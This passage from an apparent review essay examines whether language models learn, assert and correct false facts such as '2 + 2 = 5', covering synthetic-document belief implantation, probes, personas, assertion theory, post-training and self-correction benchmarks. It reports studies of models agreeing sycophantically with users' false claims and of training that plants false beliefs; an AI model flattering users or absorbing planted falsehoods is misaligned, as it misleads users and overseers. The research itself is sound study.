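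When documents disagree, their style can also affect which version a model learns. In a 2024 paper called *Formality Is Favored*, Jiahuan Li and colleagues trained models on texts that contradicted each other and varied how the texts were written. The models tended to prefer the version in formal language with fewer spelling mistakes, and larger models did so more strongly. Li and colleagues explain that a model can learn to rely on formal texts in general if those texts usually agree with most of the corpus. They could also teach models new preferences by changing which texts agreed with most of the corpus.

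If this applies to sums, a wrong answer in a badly spelled forum post should influence the model less than the same answer in a textbook. Counting the two equally would then overestimate the effect of the forum post and underestimate that of the textbook.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a weaker effect of this kind. They gave an existing model further training on documents that all supported the same false claim, and tested different versions of the documents. It made little difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented but believable, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Stating the claim directly and not contradicting it strengthened the belief most.

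These results may be compatible. Li and colleagues included two conflicting versions of a fact in the same training text, so the model could learn which style to follow. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, all the new documents on the subject agreed with each other, and only what the model had learned before contradicted them.

### How deeply a model can learn a false fact

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model trained on a falsehood believes it or only repeats it. They had a language model write 40,000 documents for each false claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

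They tested 24 false claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
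| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |

They use "belief depth" to mean how much a model treats an implanted claim like one it learned normally, and they measure it in three ways.

The first is generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it directly. One of the egregious claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers asked the model trained on this claim to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. In tests like these, the trained models often used the false claims they had learned, though less reliably when the claims were egregious.

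The second is robustness, or whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the plausible claims survived, but the egregious ones were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

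The third measure uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained new probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes found most of them but missed all five claims about later events and three of the five about earlier ones.

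*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar change, using a different way of reading a model's internal activity. On average, the original model's falsity score was 0.53 for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. After training on one false fact, a model's score for that fact fell to 0.01. Its score for other false facts was 0.32, so the training had weakened its response to them but not removed it.

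Plausibility also affected how much text the training needed. Models usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Egregious claims gained more from additional documents, and variety mattered for them too. One such claim was that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. Belief in it was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when the same amount of training repeated only 2,000 documents. The probability that the model gave to a false claim before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work.

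None of this proves that the models believed anything. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* tested four measures from an earlier study, some of which Slocum and colleagues also use. A model told to pretend that a false claim was true scored 100% on all four. Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction and found that the model stopped pretending when asked to scrutinize its own reasoning, whereas beliefs from training mostly survived. But the pretending model in *How Can You Tell* still scored nearly 100% under similar pressure, so even this difference may depend on the wording of the instructions.

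### Labelling the documents as false

Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to every training document that it was synthetic and had been put into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue. When asked directly about such a document, a model easily recognized that the contents were false. Yet when models were trained on the labelled documents, the warning made only the egregious claims less effective. Models learned the more plausible ones almost as well as they did without the warning.

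Warnings also failed to stop the model from believing the plausible false claims when the training text took the form of conversations. Training it on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claims were true worked. When the model later answered questions without that instruction, it showed no sign of believing the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the claims as part of a role, which left its usual answers unchanged.

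This complicates the earlier point that a model can learn to expect "2 + 2 = 5" only in discussions of Orwell. If a falsehood is plausible, a note that it is false may not be enough to stop a model from asserting it in other contexts. The documents were an extreme case, though. Apart from the warning, they argued for the false claim throughout, whereas an article about a popular myth normally explains what is true. A false sum is also much more like the egregious claims, where the warnings did help, than the plausible ones.

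### Whether training could implant a false sum

One of the egregious claims that Slocum and colleagues used is that mathematical results vary with place, time and conditions, so that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and π moves between 3.14 and 3.17. A model could accept this false theory about arithmetic without asserting a false sum, since it could believe that 2 + 2 has other answers elsewhere and still answer 4.

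*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a forum post, reports results for a claim of this kind. Its author trained two smaller Llama 3 models on 80,000 documents which stated that mathematical results depend on location. A probe then estimated how strongly each model represented the claim as true:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.89 |
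| 8 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The training also affected related statements. In the larger model, the average score for statements that the claim made more likely rose by 0.16, and the score for their opposites fell by 0.26. The gap between the average scores for ordinary truths and falsehoods also shrank, from 0.88 to 0.67. But training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so some of the change may come from training on a new subject rather than from the falsehood.

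The scores before training, 0.40 and 0.68 for the idea that sums depend on location, show that the probe isn't very reliable on this idea. The author had trained the probe on other kinds of statement, and it may respond to something other than truth when the subject is mathematics. The post also doesn't report whether the models got any sums wrong.

The closest test of actual answers is the student project by Kang, Jiang and Miao. Their model learned to get sums wrong when both numbers began with 42 but still did well on others. The training used wrong sums rather than documents that argued for them. The project shows that a model can learn a false pattern for one group of sums, but it doesn't show whether text about a single false sum would have the same effect.

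The results for egregious claims suggest that a model would need a large and varied set of documents to learn a false sum, and that it might give up the belief when challenged. The model can also check a false sum against a great deal of other arithmetic that it already does well, which it mostly can't do with the false law of gravity. One test would be to train a model on thousands of documents in which 2 + 2 = 5, then ask it for 2 + 2 and for sums that contain the same step, such as 12 + 2 and 32 + 42. Answers of 5, 14 and 74 would mean it had learned the false sum as an isolated fact, like a birthday, while 5, 15 and 75 would mean the documents had changed how it adds.

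## When printing a false sum counts as asserting it

A novelist who writes "2 + 2 = 5" isn't claiming it's true, and neither is a teacher who copies it from a pupil's worksheet to discuss the mistake. Premise 3 of the argument, that a model asserts whatever it prints, leaves out this difference between writing a sum and asserting it. The difference also matters for premise 1, because a model can learn to predict deliberate false sums only in certain contexts, as in the earlier Orwell example.

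### Four prompts that could end in "2 + 2 = 5"

Here are four texts that stop just before the answer:

1. A bare equation, "2 + 2 =", with nothing before it.
2. The scene near the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which Winston Smith, broken by torture, traces "2 + 2 =" in the dust on a café table.
3. A list of the sums that a child got wrong in marked homework, with "2 + 2 =" as the next line.
4. A sincere question, "What is 2 + 2?", and a reply that begins "2 + 2 =".

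The next digit in Orwell's text is 5, so a model that writes 4 misquotes the book. The homework list can continue with any answer except 4, and the answer to the sincere question is 4. The bare equation doesn't show why it was written, so the best prediction is an average over all the ways people use such a line, from tables of sums to jokes.

An invented corpus shows what this does to the error rate:

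| Text before the answer | Times in the corpus | False answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare equation | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Orwell scene | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| List of a child's mistakes | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Sincere question | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| All | 2,000 | 107 | 5.4% |

A model that ignored everything before the sum would get it wrong 5.4% of the time. But one that matched the frequencies in each context would answer the sincere question wrongly only 0.1% of the time. If the Orwell scene appeared twice as often, the overall error rate would rise to 8%, but the rate on the sincere question would stay at 0.1%.

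This works only if the clue comes before the answer. Teachers usually put the cross after a wrong sum, so a model that reads from left to right reaches "2 + 2 =" before it reaches the cross. On an ordinary worksheet, it should predict wrong answers about as often as children give them, unless something else on the page reveals which ones are wrong. A clue may also fail to stop a model from treating a falsehood as true, as Slocum and colleagues found when they labelled documents as false, although their labels did help with the most implausible claims.

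### Truthful and untruthful writers

A model may also learn to infer what kind of writer produced a text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that writers who are usually right share other traits, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and call such a group a persona. A model that recognizes the persona from the text so far can predict whether the next statement will be true, even on a subject the writer has never discussed.

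The researchers tested the idea by training a small model on equations, each labelled with an invented author. Every symbol in the equations had two meanings, and they chose one at random to count as true. For example, a symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition, the true meaning) or 1 (subtraction, the false one). Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors at most 20%. Some authors used only three of the four symbols in the training text, and the model then had to predict how they would use the fourth.

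The model predicted true answers from the truthful author and false answers from the untruthful one. If it had learned only how often each answer followed the fourth symbol, it would have made the same prediction for both authors. The pattern disappeared when the other authors were each truthful about some symbols but not others, rather than consistently truthful or untruthful. The model then predicted false answers even from the most truthful author.

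Joshi and colleagues also used probes to read answers from the model's internal activity. For the most untruthful author, the probes recovered the false answer 96% of the time and the true one 93% of the time, far more often than the answer to an unrelated operation. This small model could therefore print a false answer while also having the true one available.

But because the researchers assigned truth at random, the model can only have learned which authors agree. If careful writers shared a misconception, a model of this kind would treat it as part of the truthful persona. The author labels also made the task easier than with real text, where a model has to work out what kind of person is writing.

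The evidence from a larger model is mixed. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on 164 other questions rose from 39% to 74%, although the facts in the training questions did not help answer the new ones. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have improved partly by learning to reject the assumption in a question. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error.

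### Prompts full of false sums

If a model adjusts to the writer, a page of false sums should make another false sum more likely. The blog post *Early Results* describes a test of this with GPT-4. Each prompt contained up to 1,024 false sums of single digits, such as 1 + 3 = 18, followed by an unfinished sum. The test used 100 prompts for each number of false sums, at a temperature of 0.5.

Wrong completions became more common as the number of false sums rose to 32, less common from 32 to 128, and more common again after that. They never exceeded 38 in 100, which GPT-4 reached with 1,024 false sums and at an earlier peak. The post places that earlier peak at 128, but the trend it describes suggests 32.

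The author expected more wrong answers, since anyone who has read 32 consecutive false sums should expect the next to be false too. But the low temperature probably hid part of the effect. The false answers were spread over the numbers from 2 to 18, so each had a small probability, which a low temperature reduces further. By the earlier temperature formula, a 38% error rate at T = 0.5 corresponds to nearly 75% at T = 1, if GPT-4 spread its wrong answers as the prompts did and treated all the prompts alike.

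GPT-4 sometimes commented on the list instead of continuing it. After two false sums, eight of the 100 replies gave no number and began with phrases such as "This sequence does not follow". In these replies, GPT-4 responded to the prompt as a puzzle someone had set.

The same author later tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on questions with two possible answers, such as whether apples are red or blue. Each conversation already contained up to ten false answers from the model. With most of the instructions tried, one or two false answers made little difference, but each additional one raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points, to about 70% after ten. This happened even when the author told the model to always answer correctly. When the author told it to be consistent with its earlier answers, the error rate was above 90% after four false answers. These figures come from a corrected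 report, because a bug had distorted the first results.

The two tests aren't directly comparable. The second used a different model and a temperature of 1, and all the probability of a wrong answer fell on one option. But both show that a model's error rate on a question can change greatly while its training corpus stays the same.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) helps separate repeating a falsehood from asserting it. The researchers put a false fact in the prompt and asked questions that depended on it. They counted a reply as showing belief only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and its belief rate on simple questions was 9%. The rate rose to 86% after the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other false facts,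 each document preceded by the fact it supported.

By this standard, "according to the facts provided, 2 + 2 = 5" is a correct report of a false statement. A test that checked only for the digit 5 would count it as an error.

### Whether a model asserts anything

People who assert something vouch for it, unlike people who only read a sentence aloud. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models respond to this difference. They used the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it.

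In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed", and adds, "but I don't believe that". The models accepted this more often than when Robin sincerely asserted the whole sentence, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the differences were 6 and 15 points. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox rather than working out what Robin believed. Because the test was about Robin's statements, it doesn't show whether a model's own statements are assertions.

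In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a base model has no beliefs of its own and only plays characters who have them, so it can't literally assert a falsehood in good faith. They still distinguish kinds of false answer by asking the same question repeatedly. A model trained before the 2022 World Cup final might name France as world champions every time, much like a person with outdated information. A model making something up gives different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays.

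By this test, a model that almost always answers 32 to 17 + 25 resembles a person who has learned the wrong answer. If a model answers 4 to 2 + 2 in 99 of 100 tries and 5 in the other, the 5 is more like a slip of the tongue.

Berger and Dung (2026) object in *Mask or Mind?* that role-play theories often make no clear predictions, because "role-play" is a loose metaphor that researchers interpret in different ways. An excellent role-player is also hard to tell apart from the character it plays. Berger and Dung also discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a model which never drops a character has that character's mental states, in at least a loose sense, and is no longer just playing it. If he is right, an assistant that answered 4 to 2 + 2 in every conversation and relied on that answer in other sums would have something like a belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

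Defenders of the role-play view can reply that the model's internal processing might still be different. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a difference in Llama 3.3 70B. They had it play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe to score claims that were believed at the time but are now known to be false. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

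Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended them against a mild challenge in 14% of cases. A more thorough method that included training on the character's descriptions of itself raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. This suggests that a model can play a part with little change in how it represents the truth, but that deeper training can make the part harder to distinguish from what the model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

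Other philosophers set conditions for assertion that don't depend only on belief. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that a system's outputs have the function of describing the world and that others can sanction the system when it's wrong. They argue that base models fail the first condition. Models trained to be correct may meet it, but they fail the second. They compare these models to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints don't sanction the thermometer, because losing credibility isn't bad for it.

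Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can explain an answer, defend it and withdraw it. They compare it to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day, and call both cases proto-assertion, because the abilities that assertion requires develop gradually. They also reject the idea that a company asserts things through its chatbot, since nobody there has normally seen or endorsed the particular answer.

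Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues instead that we treat chatbots as speakers in a kind of make-believe, and that their outputs have no literal meaning. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. The comparison is still useful for arithmetic, because a calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 is broken and can mislead its user, even though on most accounts it asserts nothing.

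So we can restate the argument without the word "assert", as a claim about how often a model answers a sincere question wrongly. This only partly fixes the argument, because its premises fit different systems. Premise 1, that models copy corpus frequencies, describes base models best, and on Butlin and Viebahn's account base models don't assert anything. The systems that come closer to asserting are the ones developers have trained to be correct, and that training can make their answers differ from the corpus.

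### What post-training rewards

A program can check sums automatically, so developers can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They often also penalize the model for moving too far from the base model. If the base model gives answer i probability p_i, and the answer earns reward r_i, the ideal balance between the two is

new probability of i = p_i e^(r_i/β) / Σ p_j e^(r_j/β)

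Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away. With β = 0.2, a correct answer gains a factor of about 148 over every wrong one:

| Correct answer in the base model | Correct answer after ideal post-training |
|---|---|
| 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% |

With the earlier corpus, where 60% of the answers to 2 + 2 were "5", greedy decoding would now give the right answer. The corpus still matters, because rewards can't reinforce an answer that the base model never produces, and rare answers need stronger reinforcement. With β = 0.1, the 1% in the table would become 99.6%.

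Real training only approximates this ideal. Limite 1B's large gain after post-training is in the expected direction, but part of it may come from written reasoning, and the gain was on competition problems rather than simple sums.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training much as the persona account does. A base model can play many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, partly by reinforcing accurate answers. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, because the training also changes what kind of character the Assistant seems to be. The wider effect disappears when the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code.

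If the same holds for arithmetic, training a model to answer 5 to a sincere question could do more damage than training it to answer 5 when a user asks for a wrong answer. They did not test this prediction from their account, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

Rewards can also favour false answers. Suppose a user insists that 2 + 2 = 5, and raters give a reply 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. By the same formula, a base model that agreed 10% of the time would agree 94% of the time after training on these rewards.

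In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that models that could recognize obviously false sums still agreed with them if the user did. Further training on examples in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion made the models do this less often.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) report a newer test that used factual questions instead of sums. They tested eight small models and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. The user then contradicted the model, repeated a false answer with growing confidence and finally appealed to an authority. The models accepted the false answer in 52% to 96% of cases. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate fell from 90% in the smallest model to 55% in the largest. A model that can redo a sum might accept false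 answers less often. These rates also don't apply to the much larger models that most people use.

Dutta and colleagues also asked each question again after a model had accepted a false answer. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in only 24 of 300 cases when asked in the same conversation, but in 267 of 300 when asked in a new one. The wording also differed, which may explain part of the gap. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had accepted the false answer in 62 of 67 cases, but it gave the right one in all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. Williams and Bayne expect speakers not to contradict what they have just asserted, and by that standard the DeepSeek model had hardly asserted the false answers.

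## Whether language models correct their own mistakes

Premise 4 of the argument holds that a person would notice a false sum and correct it, which implies that a model would not. A model does have the opportunity, because it predicts each token from everything it has written so far, including its mistakes. Suppose it adds 368 and 275 column by column and forgets a carry:

1. 8 + 5 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1.
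2. 6 + 7 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. This leaves out the 1 from the first column.
3. 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 633.

It then checks the answer by subtraction and finds that 633 − 275 is 358, not 368. The answer is therefore 10 too small, which suggests an error in the tens column. With the missing 1, that column is 6 + 7 + 1 = 14, and the answer becomes 643.

To correct its own mistake, a model must detect it, repair it, and do both without being asked. A model may have only some of these abilities. It might recognize that 633 is wrong when a user asks, but not check unless asked. Or it might notice the mistake but replace 633 with another wrong number.

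The model can also repeat its mistake when it checks the answer. If it adds the numbers again and omits the same carry, it gets 633 twice and finds no error. Checking therefore works better against occasional slips than against a false rule the model has learned.

Even a successful correction only affects the current answer. Writing 643 doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is just as likely to omit the carry in the next conversation. Correcting what it has learned takes further training.

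### Asking a model to check its answer

In an early test, reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer and answer again, without any hint of whether the answer was right. On the school word problems in GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. The accuracy of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues tested these two models on only 200 questions, so GPT-4 got 13 fewer right after two reviews.

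Accuracy improved when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The model then revised an answer only if it was wrong, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. So GPT-4 could correct some of its mistakes, but it couldn't reliably identify the wrong answers.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much for a good model. If a share a of its first answers are right, and a review fixes a share f of the wrong ones but spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

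(1 − a)f − ab

GPT-4's accuracy before review, a, was 0.955. A review that corrected half of the wrong answers would raise accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points, but making 2.4% of the right answers wrong would cancel that gain.

Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's answers. This raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote among the same number of separate answers reached 88.2%. As with the chess models, voting removes scattered mistakes without requiring the model to detect them.

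Later work supports the view that detecting errors is the weak point in self-correction. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), an outside check flags a wrong answer. The model then looks for the first wrong step and restarts from the last good one, with a reported gain of 15–31%.

### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked why a model that can correct an answer afterwards doesn't do so immediately. They suggest that the training text rarely shows how. Writers usually delete the mistakes they notice before publishing, so a model that copies its corpus would have few examples of a mistake followed by its correction.

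To test this, they used a program to write school-style word problems with step-by-step solutions. A problem might state how the numbers of backpacks in various classrooms depend on each other and ask for the total in one school. They kept the arithmetic easy by replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23. So the typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the others it depended on, rather than to write a false sum.

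Ye and colleagues trained a model only on correct solutions. They then used a probe to predict, from the model's internal state just after it had named the next quantity, whether that quantity could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but at the model's own first mistakes it detected the problem only about 60% of the time. These mistakes are a small share of all cases, so missing many of them barely lowers the probe's overall score.

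The researchers conclude that the model's internal state often shows that it has made a mistake, but only once it has written the name of the quantity. A language model can't delete what it has written, so whenever the probe signalled a mistake, a program went back to the end of the previous step and had the model try again. On the hardest problems of one set, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. According to the slides for *Physics of Language Models*, even a perfect detector would have added 7 percentage points, because the model was only making another random attempt.

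They next trained new models from scratch on solutions that contained mistakes. Before each step, the program sometimes inserted a quantity that wasn't ready to calculate, followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. The models all trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more inserted mistakes saw fewer problems. The table gives their accuracy on problems with 23 operations, although no training problem in this set had more than 15:

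| Chance of an inserted mistake at each step | Accuracy if the facts came first | Accuracy if the question came first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

Contrary to the original argument, more mistakes in the training text mostly led to better answers. But every mistake here came with its correction, unlike those in the noisy worked steps that Havrilla and Iyer used. Real solutions don't come with such mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried an easy substitute. They copied a later step of the solution into an earlier place and treated it as the mistake, which raised accuracy from 78% to 91%.

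### Why the models rarely copied the inserted mistakes

The models made far fewer mistakes than their training text contained. When each step had a 20% chance of an inserted mistake, and each mistake had a 20% chance of being followed by another, the text averaged 0.25 mistakes per step, so a 15-step solution would contain about four. The model trained on this text went back less than 0.3 times per problem. At 50%, a 15-step solution would contain about 15 mistakes, but the model went back only two to four times.

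This is consistent with frequency matching because, as in the 2 + 2 example, low temperature filters out mistakes that are spread over many alternatives. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. If half the training examples go wrong there, and the choices are spread evenly within each group, each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so greedy decoding picks a correct one.

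Frequency matching would also predict correct final answers at T = 1. In this training text, the marker for going back follows every mistake, and every solution ends with the correct answer. A model that copied the text perfectly would make many mistakes and correct them all before giving its final answer.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates a model's ability to correct a mistake from its tendency to do so unasked. It puts the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and a program starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the mistake.

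Tsui calls this gap the blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered simple questions correctly 99.7% of the time when the user made the mistake, but 42.7% of the time when the mistake was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions was therefore about 57%. Among 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5% over all tests.

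The tests used 286 simple questions, 1,313 school word problems with a mistake added to the solution, and 448 problems with solutions in which language models had made real mistakes. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply. Average accuracy for the 14 models was as follows:

| Test | Mistake in the model's reply | Mistake in the reply, then "Wait" | Mistake in the user's message |
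|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School word problems | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Real model mistakes | 20% | 50% | 62% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these mistakes but didn't start to do so on their own. Tsui traces this to post-training. In five common sets of ordinary training conversations, more than half of the examples contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

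Correction rates varied widely between models. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the mistakes in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from fewer than 1%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports that many models, including models without special training in long reasoning, correct mistakes inserted into their worked steps. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected inserted mistakes unprompted in 27% of cases.

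Tsui's main test doesn't settle whether models are better at correcting someone else's mistakes than ones they would make themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that a few small models had actually made and put them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even though the mistakes appeared to be someone else's. The 64.5% figure describes the experiment and isn't an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use.

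### What doubt does to right and wrong steps

Adding "Wait" to every answer would also cast doubt on correct ones. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured both effects. Four small models solved mathematics problems and stated after each step how confident they were in it. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each solution, and then had the model continue from there, either normally or after a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error:

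| Model | Average confidence in its first wrong step | Right answer when it continued normally | Right answer after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 13.4% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 3.0% | 43.0% |

The models made these mistakes themselves, on problems that each model solved only some of the time. Their stated confidence was almost useless for detecting the mistakes. After a wrong step, a model's confidence that its solution was still on track fell by 10 points or more in fewer than 2% of cases for three of the models, and in about 9% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B.

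Theron also tried a weaker hint by changing the confidence written after the step to 10%. When the step was wrong, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 21% of the time with a written confidence of 10%, compared with 11% of the time with a written confidence of 95%. When the step was correct, the lower confidence reduced the share of right answers from 82% to 69%, because the model abandoned correct work. Theron calculated that a program that flagged steps with low confidence would help this model more than it hurt only if at least 56% of the flagged steps were wrong. The threshold was 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and 67% for Mistral 7B.

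### Models that reason before they answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work without a corpus full of corrections. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that forgets a carry but fixes the mistake and gives the correct answer, 643, gets the same reward as if it had made no mistake, while one that answers 633 gets none. If the model already checks its work sometimes, and checking leads to more right answers, training makes checking more common.

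Reasoning models do much better on Tsui's test. Their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correctly answered 92% of the school word problems when the mistake was in its own reply and 89% when it was in the user's message.

Language models have also become better at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave models worked solutions and asked for the first wrong step. In multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 91% of the time. But reasoning may not explain all of this progress, because two versions of Qwen3-30B scored almost the same, 76.4% with reasoning and 76.0% without.

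In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine reasoning models partway through a problem, added a wrong step and let them continue. Most models still reached the right answer in nearly every case. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in one solution. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved results by less than one percentage point on average, probably because the models already tended to write that the step might be wrong.

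The researchers found that expressions of doubt became more common just after an inserted mistake. When they had another model rewrite the earlier reasoning in a more confident style, with the same content, doubts became rarer and accuracy fell. This suggests that the doubts help models recover and aren't just a habit of speech. The models could already solve all the problems in this experiment, though, so they probably would not have made the inserted mistakes themselves.

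Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared inserted mistakes with natural ones. They placed false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. In one example, the false sum led the model to an answer of $20, but it then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered in this way in 55% to 78% of the school word problems. Qwen3-4B more often corrected its reasoning openly, in 43% of these problems and 82% of harder ones.

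Phan and colleagues propose that the models detect the mistake internally without writing this down. Another explanation is that the models ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again, but the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question and left the model with only the faulty reasoning.

When no mistakes were inserted, the models rarely recovered from their own. On the school word problems, their reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion 4% to 18% of the time. The final answer was right in only 5% to 11% of those cases, as calculated from the paper's figures. Phan and colleagues also observed that when a model answered correctly, its reasoning was usually correct throughout, and when it answered wrongly, the mistake usually remained to the end.

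Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *First Try Matters*, which tested eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They looked at what the models wrote after first arriving at an answer. More than 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, and most models corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of checks. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This method counts only corrections made after a complete answer, so it would leave out a wrong carry that a model fixed halfway through a sum.

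They then trained two ordinary models on examples of reasoning that each contained one to six candidate answers. Training on examples with six answers made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on examples with one, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Training on examples of checking can therefore make a model more accurate without making it much better at correcting itself.

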